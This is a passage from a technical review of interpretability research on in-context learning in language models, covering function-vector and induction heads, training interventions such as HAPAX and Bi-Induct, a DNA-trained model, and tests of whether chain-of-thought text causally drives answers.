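If the replacement raises the probability of the correct antonym from 10% to 14%, for instance, the head scores 0.04. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the team took the ten heads with the highest average scores, out of 448, and added their average outputs together. This sum is the function vector for the task. They added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the layers:

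| Model | Accuracy without examples | With the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, and the test included only questions the model got right with ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

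The transplant shows that the vector is enough to trigger the task in a model that can already do it. Because the vector is an average over many prompts, it can't contain the answer to a new question, so the rest of the network has to compute the answer. Consistent with this, adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect, probably because too few layers remained to do so.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a test of how a model uses a function vector once it has been added. The tasks were abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, a function vector raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. When the researchers also ablated nine heads that retrieve the item to be repeated, accuracy fell to 13%, even with the vector still added. However,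 they had multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, making it much stronger than the combined output of the heads that produced it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes failed attempts to induce tasks with function vectors in Gemma 3 models.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, following Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads by each score were mostly different. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, since the top function-vector heads typically had higher induction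 scores than 90–95% of all heads.

This correlation can distort the results of an ablation. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors, and the damage may come from losing those. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice, the second time sparing the top 2% of the other kind of head. They replaced each chosen head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

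- Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, and the gap widened with model size.
- Removing induction heads hurt as well, but when the team spared the top function-vector heads, the loss in models above a billion parameters was about what removing random heads would cause.
- In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally.

So few-shot accuracy, the accuracy on a task shown by a few examples, depends mainly on function-vector heads in these models. The comparison is slightly uneven because a head gets a high function-vector score by improving few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures an attention pattern. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which rules out the simplest kind of circularity. Even so, one would still expect heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers to matter more for those answers. The result is therefore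 stronger evidence that induction heads are not the main mechanism than that function-vector heads are the complete mechanism.

### Why the token-loss difference gives another answer

Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite pattern when they measured the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though this was less clear in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure.

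Few-shot accuracy depends on one answer at the end of a prompt that demonstrates a task, while the token-loss difference averages over all kinds of ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur. Without induction heads, a model might be worse at predicting the tenth "Dursley" in a passage but still identify the task in a few-shot prompt that asks for the capital of Australia.

The difference between a model's loss early and late in a text can also hide damage from an ablation. Suppose the loss is 2.9 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises both losses by 0.3, the model predicts much worse at both points, but the difference is still 0.4. Kapl, Maile and colleagues found something close to this in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). When they removed 9% of the heads, chosen by function-vector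 score, the loss rose early in the text and the increase then largely levelled off. When they removed the same share by induction score, the increase kept growing with position, which the token-loss difference does detect.

A poor model can also score well on this measure. Olsson and colleagues found about the same value, 0.4, in two-layer models and in one with 13 billion parameters, although nobody would expect the two to learn equally well from examples. The larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts.

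### Models that grow or loop

Kapl and colleagues compared three models of about the same depth, trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle, and the copies then trained separately. The third had 28 layers and ran the middle eight twice.

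In all three models, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads, and the token-loss difference more on induction heads, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models. But when the team removed a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. The twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model began as copies of only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from just two. This may be why the difference appeared only in the larger ablations, since the copies could have done the same job when only a few heads were removed.

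The grown model is more informative about the roles of structure and training. It had the same final architecture, objective and data as the ordinary model, so the difference must come from how its layers were built up during training. The looped model also differs in architecture, because it reuses weights. Neither result shows that induction heads or function-vector heads are indispensable, but the balance between them can shift while the training text stays the same.

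### A task the model has probably never seen

Many of the tasks in these experiments, such as naming capitals, appear in models' training data. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task that probably doesn't. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and ends with 3 + 3 =. All six models they tested could learn to answer 7, and accuracy rose with the number of examples.

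To find the circuit in Gemma 2 9B, they ran the model on the off-by-one prompt and replaced activations along chosen paths with those from a prompt with ordinary sums. If the answer moved from 7 towards 6, that path had helped add the extra one. They propose the following account:

1. At each equals sign in the examples, early layers work out the ordinary sum.
2. At the answer that follows, one group of heads attends back to the equals sign and registers that the answer is one too high.
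3. At the last equals sign, a second group attends to the earlier answers and brings over the instruction to add one.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

The arrangement resembles the induction circuit, with an earlier head that attends one token back and a later head that retrieves what the earlier one stored. But the later heads here retrieve an operation rather than a token.

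With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the outputs of six heads in the second group were replaced with those from ordinary addition, it got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The important heads each had a different effect. For an input *x*, one made *x* + 1 more likely, another made *x* − 1 less likely, and a third made all digits above *x* more likely. Together, the outputs of nine such heads amounted to adding one.

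This result better fits Hahn and Goyal's idea that models recombine familiar operations than the idea that they recognise a complete task from training. It also shows that the standard list of function-vector heads is incomplete. In Llama 2 7B, the heads that carry the extra one are in layers 29 to 31, while those Todd and colleagues identified are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads have a similar function in multi-step tasks. If so, a search based on one-step tasks will miss them.

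### From dependence to explanation

These ablations show that a particular model depends on a component for a particular task, but the dependence may not hold in other models. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and tested how well they could still copy from context. Copying got clearly worse in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family.

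Saldaña Ulloa also removed the feed-forward block in the same layer, which did about as much damage as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. A feed-forward block is much larger than a head and processes every position, so removing it may disrupt all the later layers. Removing a head may do the same to a lesser degree. A drop in performance shows that the model needs the component, but further tests are needed to tell whether the component does the copying or supplies something that copying requires.

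A small drop is just as hard to interpret, because other components may take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used the weights to sort heads into groups that communicate closely. In the group with the most induction heads, the five that earlier behavioural tests had identified accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit from copying. Removing any one of the group's other heads had almost no effect, but together they contained backup machinery. The weak effect in GPT-2 could have a similar explanation.

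Components can also work against each other. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models on prompts that labelled each pair of digits A or B by a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting.

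In the smallest model, the supporting and suppressing heads cancelled each other out on one family of rules. Wang measured the log of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. Removing the supporting heads lowered it by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both hardly changed it. Someone who only removed both groups together might have concluded that none of the heads mattered. The model scored 54.6% on this task, only slightly better than guessing, so the pattern may differ where a model performs well. The heads' roles also depended on the task, since one group suppressed right answers about digits but supported right answers about antonyms.

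The choice of measure can reverse a result. On the other family of rules, removing both groups from the same model lowered the average log ratio by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. The average includes large losses on a few prompts, whereas accuracy counts only whether the right label scored highest.

An ablation also doesn't show that only the removed component could produce in-context learning. Xie and colleagues' LSTM and Wurgaft and colleagues' one-layer urn networks both learned in context without induction heads. Even within a transformer, there can be alternatives, since GPT-2 seems to have a second way to build an induction head. Attention heads may be the easiest solution for a transformer to learn, but an experiment on an already trained model can't establish that.

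Switching off or transplanting a component also can't show why it formed. To investigate this, Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints from seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from carrying function vectors to induction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually afterwards.

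Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why these heads' induction scores fall during training. A head may learn induction first and then replace it with a mechanism that works better. Or it may do both at once, which lowers its induction score because its attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy badly. But some of those heads never had high induction scores, so learning induction first can't be necessary for every head. The checkpoints show the order in which these abilities appeared, but to find out whether one led to the other, researchers would have to suppress or boost induction during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

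## Training experiments that change the loss, the data or the domain

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that ablating a head in a finished model can't show that a capability developed because the head formed. To test that, researchers have to change something during training and compare the resulting models.

### Bursty data and rare classes

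In an early experiment that varied the training data, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after eight labelled examples. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called "bursty", the character to be labelled had already appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could also find the label in the sequence.

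The team tested which method a network had learned by showing it two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random. In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose, when the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600 (which made each one rarer), and when a character could have different labels in different sequences. All three changes made memorising less useful or harder. Both methods give the right answer on a bursty training sequence, so the test measures which one the network tends to use. Chan and colleagues therefore call the effect a bias.

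Most networks gained one ability at the expense of the other. Both survived when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies following Zipf's law:

$$p(\text{class of rank } r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}.$$

With α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The network memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from the context.

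The team then replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a simpler recurrent network of the same depth and size. None of the recurrent networks did better than chance with any of the training settings the team tried. Every run used the same objective, so the differences must come from the data and the architecture, and in this setup a network needed the right kind of both. Recurrent networks don't always fail, though. Xie and colleagues' LSTM learned in context better than their transformers did.

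### How an induction head forms

Chan and colleagues linked data to behaviour but did not examine the circuit that connects them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how training builds such a circuit, an induction head, in a very small transformer. The transformer receives *N* pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each, and a final layer that computes the output.

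They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of the 19 parameters became large, and together they make an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, in the first layer.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item, in the second layer.
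- γ copies the label found in this way to the output.

When the team allowed only these three to change, training followed almost the same course, and slightly faster.

Under further simplifying assumptions, they also proved that the three parameters grow in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. At first, attention spreads over the whole context and returns an average of everything in it. The right label is part of that average, so copying the average to the output lowers the loss a little, and γ grows. Attending more to the right label then lowers the loss too, and the untrained first layer already gives each label a faint trace of its item, which is enough for β to start growing. Once β and γ have grown, a sharper trace lowers the loss a lot, so α grows quickly.

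The trace weakens as the context gets longer. The time until γ emerges grows in proportion to *N*, the number of pairs, but the time until the whole head forms grows with *N*², so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form. Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursty data may help by bringing matching items closer together, which would shorten the effective context, but they have not tested this.

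The objective in this task rewards only copying the right label, so it is not very surprising that training produces a copying circuit. The order and speed of learning are more informative. In language models, which have much else to learn, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether the heads form at all depends strongly on how often token pairs recur in the training text and how reliable those repetitions are.

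*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes training runs that briefly gave extra weight to tokens an induction head could predict. This sped up the formation of induction heads when they were already late in forming, but delayed or prevented their formation when done early in training. The effect of data therefore also depends on what the network has already learned, which a description of the data and objective would miss if it ignored their order.

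### Removing the reward for copying

Olsson and colleagues had already changed the architecture to help induction heads form, but measured the effect with the token-loss difference, which depends heavily on copying. The opposite experiment is to hinder induction heads and test whether a model can still learn tasks that copying can't solve.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to suppress induction heads directly by penalizing their attention pattern. The pattern weakened, but the model could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose too high, but a 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times as many strong induction heads as usual. The models still developed ways to copy as long as the training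 text rewarded copying.

They therefore changed what the loss rewards. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where *U* contains the positions at which the pair (*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x<sub>t</sub>*) has not occurred earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count. The model still reads it, but training neither rewards a good prediction there nor punishes a bad one.

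The team trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text, with the same architecture and initial weights. One used the ordinary loss and the other used HAPAX, which left 31.7% of the tokens out of the loss. After training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the standard model's. It was also much worse at tasks whose answer is in the prompt. For example, it picked out the first of three listed words 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the standard model.

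To test whether skipping nearly a third of the tokens would harm a model whichever tokens they were, the team trained a third model that skipped the same number of positions at random, and stopped it after 5,000 steps. At that point it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so the HAPAX model's low accuracy came from which tokens it skipped rather than how many.

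### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance, and a model can do fairly well by repeating answers from the examples. The team therefore repeated each test with examples that never contained the right answer.

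| Tasks | Standard model | HAPAX | Standard, answer kept out of the examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classification of passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
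| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Across all tasks, the HAPAX model did about as well as the standard model on the ordinary test and better when the examples left out the answer. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

The advantage in the second test partly reflects a bias against repetition. At every position that HAPAX includes in the loss, the previous token and the correct next token form a new pair, so copying whatever followed that previous token earlier is always wrong. The loss therefore penalizes induction, and a model trained this way will tend to avoid answers that have just appeared, which helps when the right answer is never among them. Sentiment classification, where the answer is either "positive" or "negative", shows this most clearly. In the ordinary test, the standard model got 65% right and the HAPAX model 17%. When all five examples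 had the opposite label to the test item, the standard model got 3% right and the HAPAX model 37%.

Tasks in which each example has its own answer are better evidence. In the ordinary test, the HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard model, and the right capital 42% of the time, compared with 30%. The bias may help a little on these tasks too, but it can't supply the name of a capital.

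### What remains of the induction heads

In the standard model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached an induction score above 80%. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its rise took about 1,800 steps. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of the ten in the standard model. Function-vector heads still formed, and ablating them hurt performance on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

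This largely answers the question that Yin and Steinhardt's checkpoints left open, because function-vector heads can evidently form without the usual sharp rise in induction. HAPAX doesn't remove induction completely, so it is less clear whether these heads could form without any. Some of the remaining induction may come from the initial weights. When the team fed an untrained network the output of a layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model, the highest induction score in the untrained network rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among those that later became strong induction heads.

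A stricter version of HAPAX also skipped tokens that resembled predictable ones, 52.5% of the total. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 89%, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9% in the ordinary test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. The tasks may need some induction, or the model may just have lost too much of its training signal. The random-masking control can't distinguish between these explanations because it matched only the lighter mask.

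The main comparison uses one random seed per condition. Two more seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, gave similar results. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, which scored 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without it in the ordinary test. All these models are small and weak by current standards, and a larger model might rely on induction heads in ways that an accuracy of 20% would not reveal. Still, the finding is fairly strong evidence against the idea that other in-context learning depends on the sudden appearance of induction heads. Both models had the same architecture, text and initial weights, so the objective alone accounts for the difference in copying, and changing it did not remove the ability to do the other tasks.

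The token-loss difference would have suggested the reverse, because it jumped in the standard model and got worse in the HAPAX model, even as the HAPAX model learned to do the tasks. When the team computed it only at positions that copying can't predict, the jump in the standard model disappeared and the two models were about equal.

### Adding practice at copying

If weakening induction heads does so little harm to these tasks, strengthening them might not help much either. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method they call Bi-Induct, which adds snippets to ordinary training text. For some models, each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Other models got snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of the two kinds. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share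 fell steadily to zero by the end. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, all the models, including one trained only on natural text, used the same amount of computation.

Training with snippets did not reliably improve performance. On 14 standard benchmarks with a few examples per prompt, the best billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 24.3%, and the natural-text model averaged 24.2%. On 19 simple tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the natural-text model was clearly the best at that size. The models trained with snippets were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, perhaps because they were trained on less of it.

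Sabry and Belz state in their abstract that the snippets reliably increase induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller sizes. At those sizes, the snippet-trained models had slightly more induction heads than the natural-text models, and the heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 heads that showed some induction, while the best snippet-trained model had six.

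Training on reversed snippets had hardly any visible effect on the attention heads it was meant to produce. Scores for reversed copying never rose above about 0.04, even in models trained on those snippets. Training on data where a circuit would be useful doesn't guarantee that the circuit will develop, at least in the form the researchers measure.

### Visible and load-bearing circuits

We can detect a circuit, for example by the attention pattern of an induction head, even when removing it wouldn't make the model's behaviour worse. Suppose a network has two heads that can each copy the right token on their own. Both will have high induction scores, but removing one changes nothing because the other can still copy the token. In a network with only one such head, total measured induction is lower, but removing that head destroys the ability to copy.

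Sabry and Belz removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, then compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 simple tasks, first for induction heads and then for random ones.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
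| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz conclude that a model trained on natural text relies on a few essential heads, while one trained with the snippets uses several heads that can replace one another.

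The evidence for this is weaker than the first figure in each cell suggests. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the natural-text model no longer loses the most accuracy at 0.5 billion parameters. It loses 10.4 points more than with random heads, while the model trained on repeated snippets loses 14.1 more. The evidence is strongest at a billion parameters, where the natural-text model loses the most with or without this subtraction. With it, however, the natural-text model loses only about two points more than the model trained on reversed snippets.

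A small drop in performance without the strongest induction heads also doesn't mean that induction is unimportant to a model, since spare heads may still perform it. Still, models trained with the same objective and architecture on slightly different data did about equally well on benchmarks but differed in how much performance they lost without those heads, so a benchmark score is little evidence of which circuit a model relies on.

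### Practice at combining definitions

The snippets in Bi-Induct taught a skill that language models learn anyway. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, studied a skill that many models lack. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as *-or* for "big", *-um* for "one" and *-nak* for "many". The prompt then shows most of the combinations, including *zud-or-um* for one big *zud*, and asks for the word for many big *wugs*. The definitions give *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the ending from the most similar example will output *wug-or-um*.

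Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied the answer while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion gave the correct one.

The team tried several ways of changing this by further training:

- Penalising the attention of ten heads that favoured the copied answer brought their attention to the misleading ending close to zero. The model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, still never wrote the correct form.
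- Training on another billion tokens with natural passages that define a term and later use it had no effect on the larger SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters.
- Replacing 3% of that model's training text with artificial documents that define endings and then ask for combinations worked quickly. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the probability of the two answers fell from 82% to almost nothing. By the end, the model wrote the correct form nearly every time.

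The first result resembles Şahin and colleagues' failed penalty. In both cases researchers targeted a circuit directly, but this did not produce the behaviour they wanted. Blocking the mechanism behind a wrong answer doesn't give a model the ability to produce the right one. Here, the model gained that ability through a change in the data that made the right answer necessary for a low loss.

After similar training, five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored perfectly or nearly so on the made-up words but did not improve overall on other tests of combining instructions. Training on exercises based on real documents instead taught the 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow unfamiliar labels. Its accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points on two text-classification datasets and by 4 on a third, but the made-up words remained as hard as before. The team interpreted the exercises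 and the artificial documents as training different uses of the prompt. The results fit this interpretation, but both methods were tested only on models of modest size.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, through its original training. They blocked attention from the answer position to particular words in the prompt and measured how much this shifted the balance between the two answers. Early in training, the misleading ending mattered more than the word "many". This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but the model's accuracy on a four-way choice didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion. The model's use of its prompt therefore changed well before its accuracy improved, which is one reason to be careful about dating an internal change by a jump in scores.

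### A model trained on DNA

All the natural training text in these experiments is human writing or computer code. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked whether in-context learning needs such text. They compared two families of already trained models, Qwen3 and Evo2. Qwen3 was trained on text, and Evo2 on genomes represented as sequences of the four nucleotides A, C, G and T.

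The tasks were 100 functions that turn one eight-bit string into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. Each prompt gave 1 to 128 examples and then a new string. Two randomly chosen nucleotides stood for 0 and 1 in Evo2's prompts, and two randomly chosen digits stood for them in Qwen3's, so neither model could have learned much in training about what these particular strings meant.

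In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got over 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model about 35%. Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse than either family and didn't improve with more examples.

The comparison holds some things fixed and leaves others free:

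| | Largest Qwen3 model tested | Largest Evo2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Next token | Next nucleotide |
| Training computation | 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Training data | 36 trillion tokens of text | 9.3 trillion nucleotides |
| Parameters | 14 billion | 40 billion |
| Architecture | Transformer | StripedHyena 2, which mixes convolution and attention layers |

A convolution layer combines each position with others at fixed distances, whereas attention selects positions by their content. Because the models differ in both data and architecture, the study can't attribute the gap in accuracy to either one. It also doesn't show that Evo2 is better at learning from context. Qwen3 got only one of eight trials (12.5%) right when the task was to repeat the string unchanged, but Breslow and colleagues note that it does this easily when arrows and line breaks separate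 the examples. Each function had only eight trials for each combination of model and number of examples.

Some of the success could come from looking up similar examples. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a prompt with 128 examples shows half of them, and on average about four of those examples differ from a new string in a single bit. If the function ignores that bit, copying the example's output gives the right answer. Copying can't explain every case, because Evo2 also got five out of eight right both when the task was to repeat the string and when it was to flip every bit, and in those tasks no two inputs share an output.

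Evo2's success shows that in-context learning requires neither human language nor a pure transformer. Breslow and colleagues cite studies by Grazzi and colleagues and by Park and colleagues that also found in-context learning in other architectures. But Evo2 still has attention layers, so its success doesn't show that a model can learn in context without them.

Breslow and colleagues take their results to support the view that in-context learning comes from compressing any large body of data with enough patterns in it. The results fit Chan and colleagues' explanation about equally well, because genomes are full of repeated sequences and recurring motifs and may well share the burstiness of language. Breslow and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true. They used models that were already trained, so they could not vary the training DNA to find out which of its properties matter.

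## Interventions on chain-of-thought text and activations

The expressivity theorems leave open whether a trained model uses its written steps. To find out, researchers either edit the words in those steps or keep the words and replace the activations at their positions. In very small networks, they can also trace the circuit that reads one step and writes the next.

### How an iteration head keeps its place

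In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to update a state for each input in a list. In one task, the inputs are bits, and the state starts at 0 and flips at every 1, so the final state shows whether the number of 1s is odd. The network reads the whole list and an end marker, then writes the successive states, one for each input.

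To write the next state, the network needs the last state and the next input. The last state is the token it has just written, so it is already in the residual stream at the current position. The next input is earlier in the prompt, and most of the circuit is used to find it. Suppose the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 are in positions 1 to 4, the end marker is in position 5, and the network has written the first two states, 1 and 1, in positions 6 and 7.

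1. The first head attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward block helps to compute 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the third input comes next.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and copies the input there, a 1.
4. The second feed-forward block combines this with the last state, 1, and the network writes 0.

Only the fourth step depends on the rule for updating the state. A network trained to copy bits reached 100% accuracy on the odd-or-even task in fewer than 20 passes through the data when only its second feed-forward block was retrained. Stopping either head from attending to its target reduced accuracy to near chance. Removing all other attention routes left accuracy at 100%.

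The training data affected how quickly the circuit formed. A network trained only on the odd-or-even task needed about 1,000 passes to learn it, while one that first practised a rule in which input order matters needed fewer than 300. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that the odd-or-even task is slow to learn because it has many solutions, which pull the weights in different directions. Some networks found other solutions. Those with little room in their activations sometimes attended only to every second input, and even a one-layer network, which can't contain this circuit, learned to write the correct steps, so correct steps aren't enough to identify the circuit that produced them.

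### An automaton in the feed-forward blocks

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a larger network, similar to GPT-2, on a task like the swaps among five objects. After each rearrangement, the network had to write the order of the objects, which was one of 60 possible orders. Activation patching showed that attention heads bring the next rearrangement to the position of the last written order, and that feed-forward blocks in the late layers do most of the updating. The last of these blocks alone supplied 72% of the increase in the correct order's score.

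Many different histories lead to the same order, and an automaton, a machine that remembers only its current state, would treat them all alike. To test for this, the team compared the sets of active neurons, *N* and *N*′, on two prompts:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}.$$

The overlap was close to 1 when both prompts led to the same next order and close to 0 when they led to different ones.

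The team also put false orders into the text. False entries before the last one hardly affected accuracy, but a false last entry reduced it to 1.7%. A network that correctly updated the false order would nearly always give a wrong answer, because the same rearrangement applied to a different order gives a different result. However, a network guessing at random among the 60 orders would also score 1.7%. To tell these two cases apart, one would have to check whether the network's answer follows from the false entry.

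After training on sequences with a false last entry, the network got 89.6% of these cases right. The true previous order could now be decoded from its activations until the last layer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to retrieve it from the hidden states of an earlier step. The network had learned to override its own text through a change in training data, with the same architecture and task.

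Unlike a true automaton, a version of the network trained on up to 20 rearrangements became less accurate on longer sequences. It scored 99% with 20 rearrangements, 87% with 22 and 0% with 30. An LSTM trained on the same lengths made no errors.

### Editing the text in larger models

Nobody can trace a large model's reasoning circuit this completely, so the first tests changed the text of the model's reasoning instead. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

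They also cut the reasoning short at different points. On algebra problems, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with none more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. Without reasoning, the model got only 28% of the algebra problems right but 96% of the easiest science questions, so it may have had little need for reasoning there. But a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

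Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve performance, as in the original work on chain-of-thought prompting, so extra computation did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so a code hidden in the phrasing did not explain it either. On most tasks, larger models depended less on the reasoning they had written.

If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its chain of thought, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. A changed answer shows that the text had an effect, but not where in the network the effect occurred. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that most such tests rule out specific ways an explanation could be unfaithful but don't show that it is faithful.

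### Patching one step of a lookup

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed a test in which each intervention has a predicted result. The model receives a list of facts about made-up names and has to follow a chain of two to six links, or hops, writing down each name it reaches. In this small example of the same kind, the question asks for the rival of Zorp's guide:

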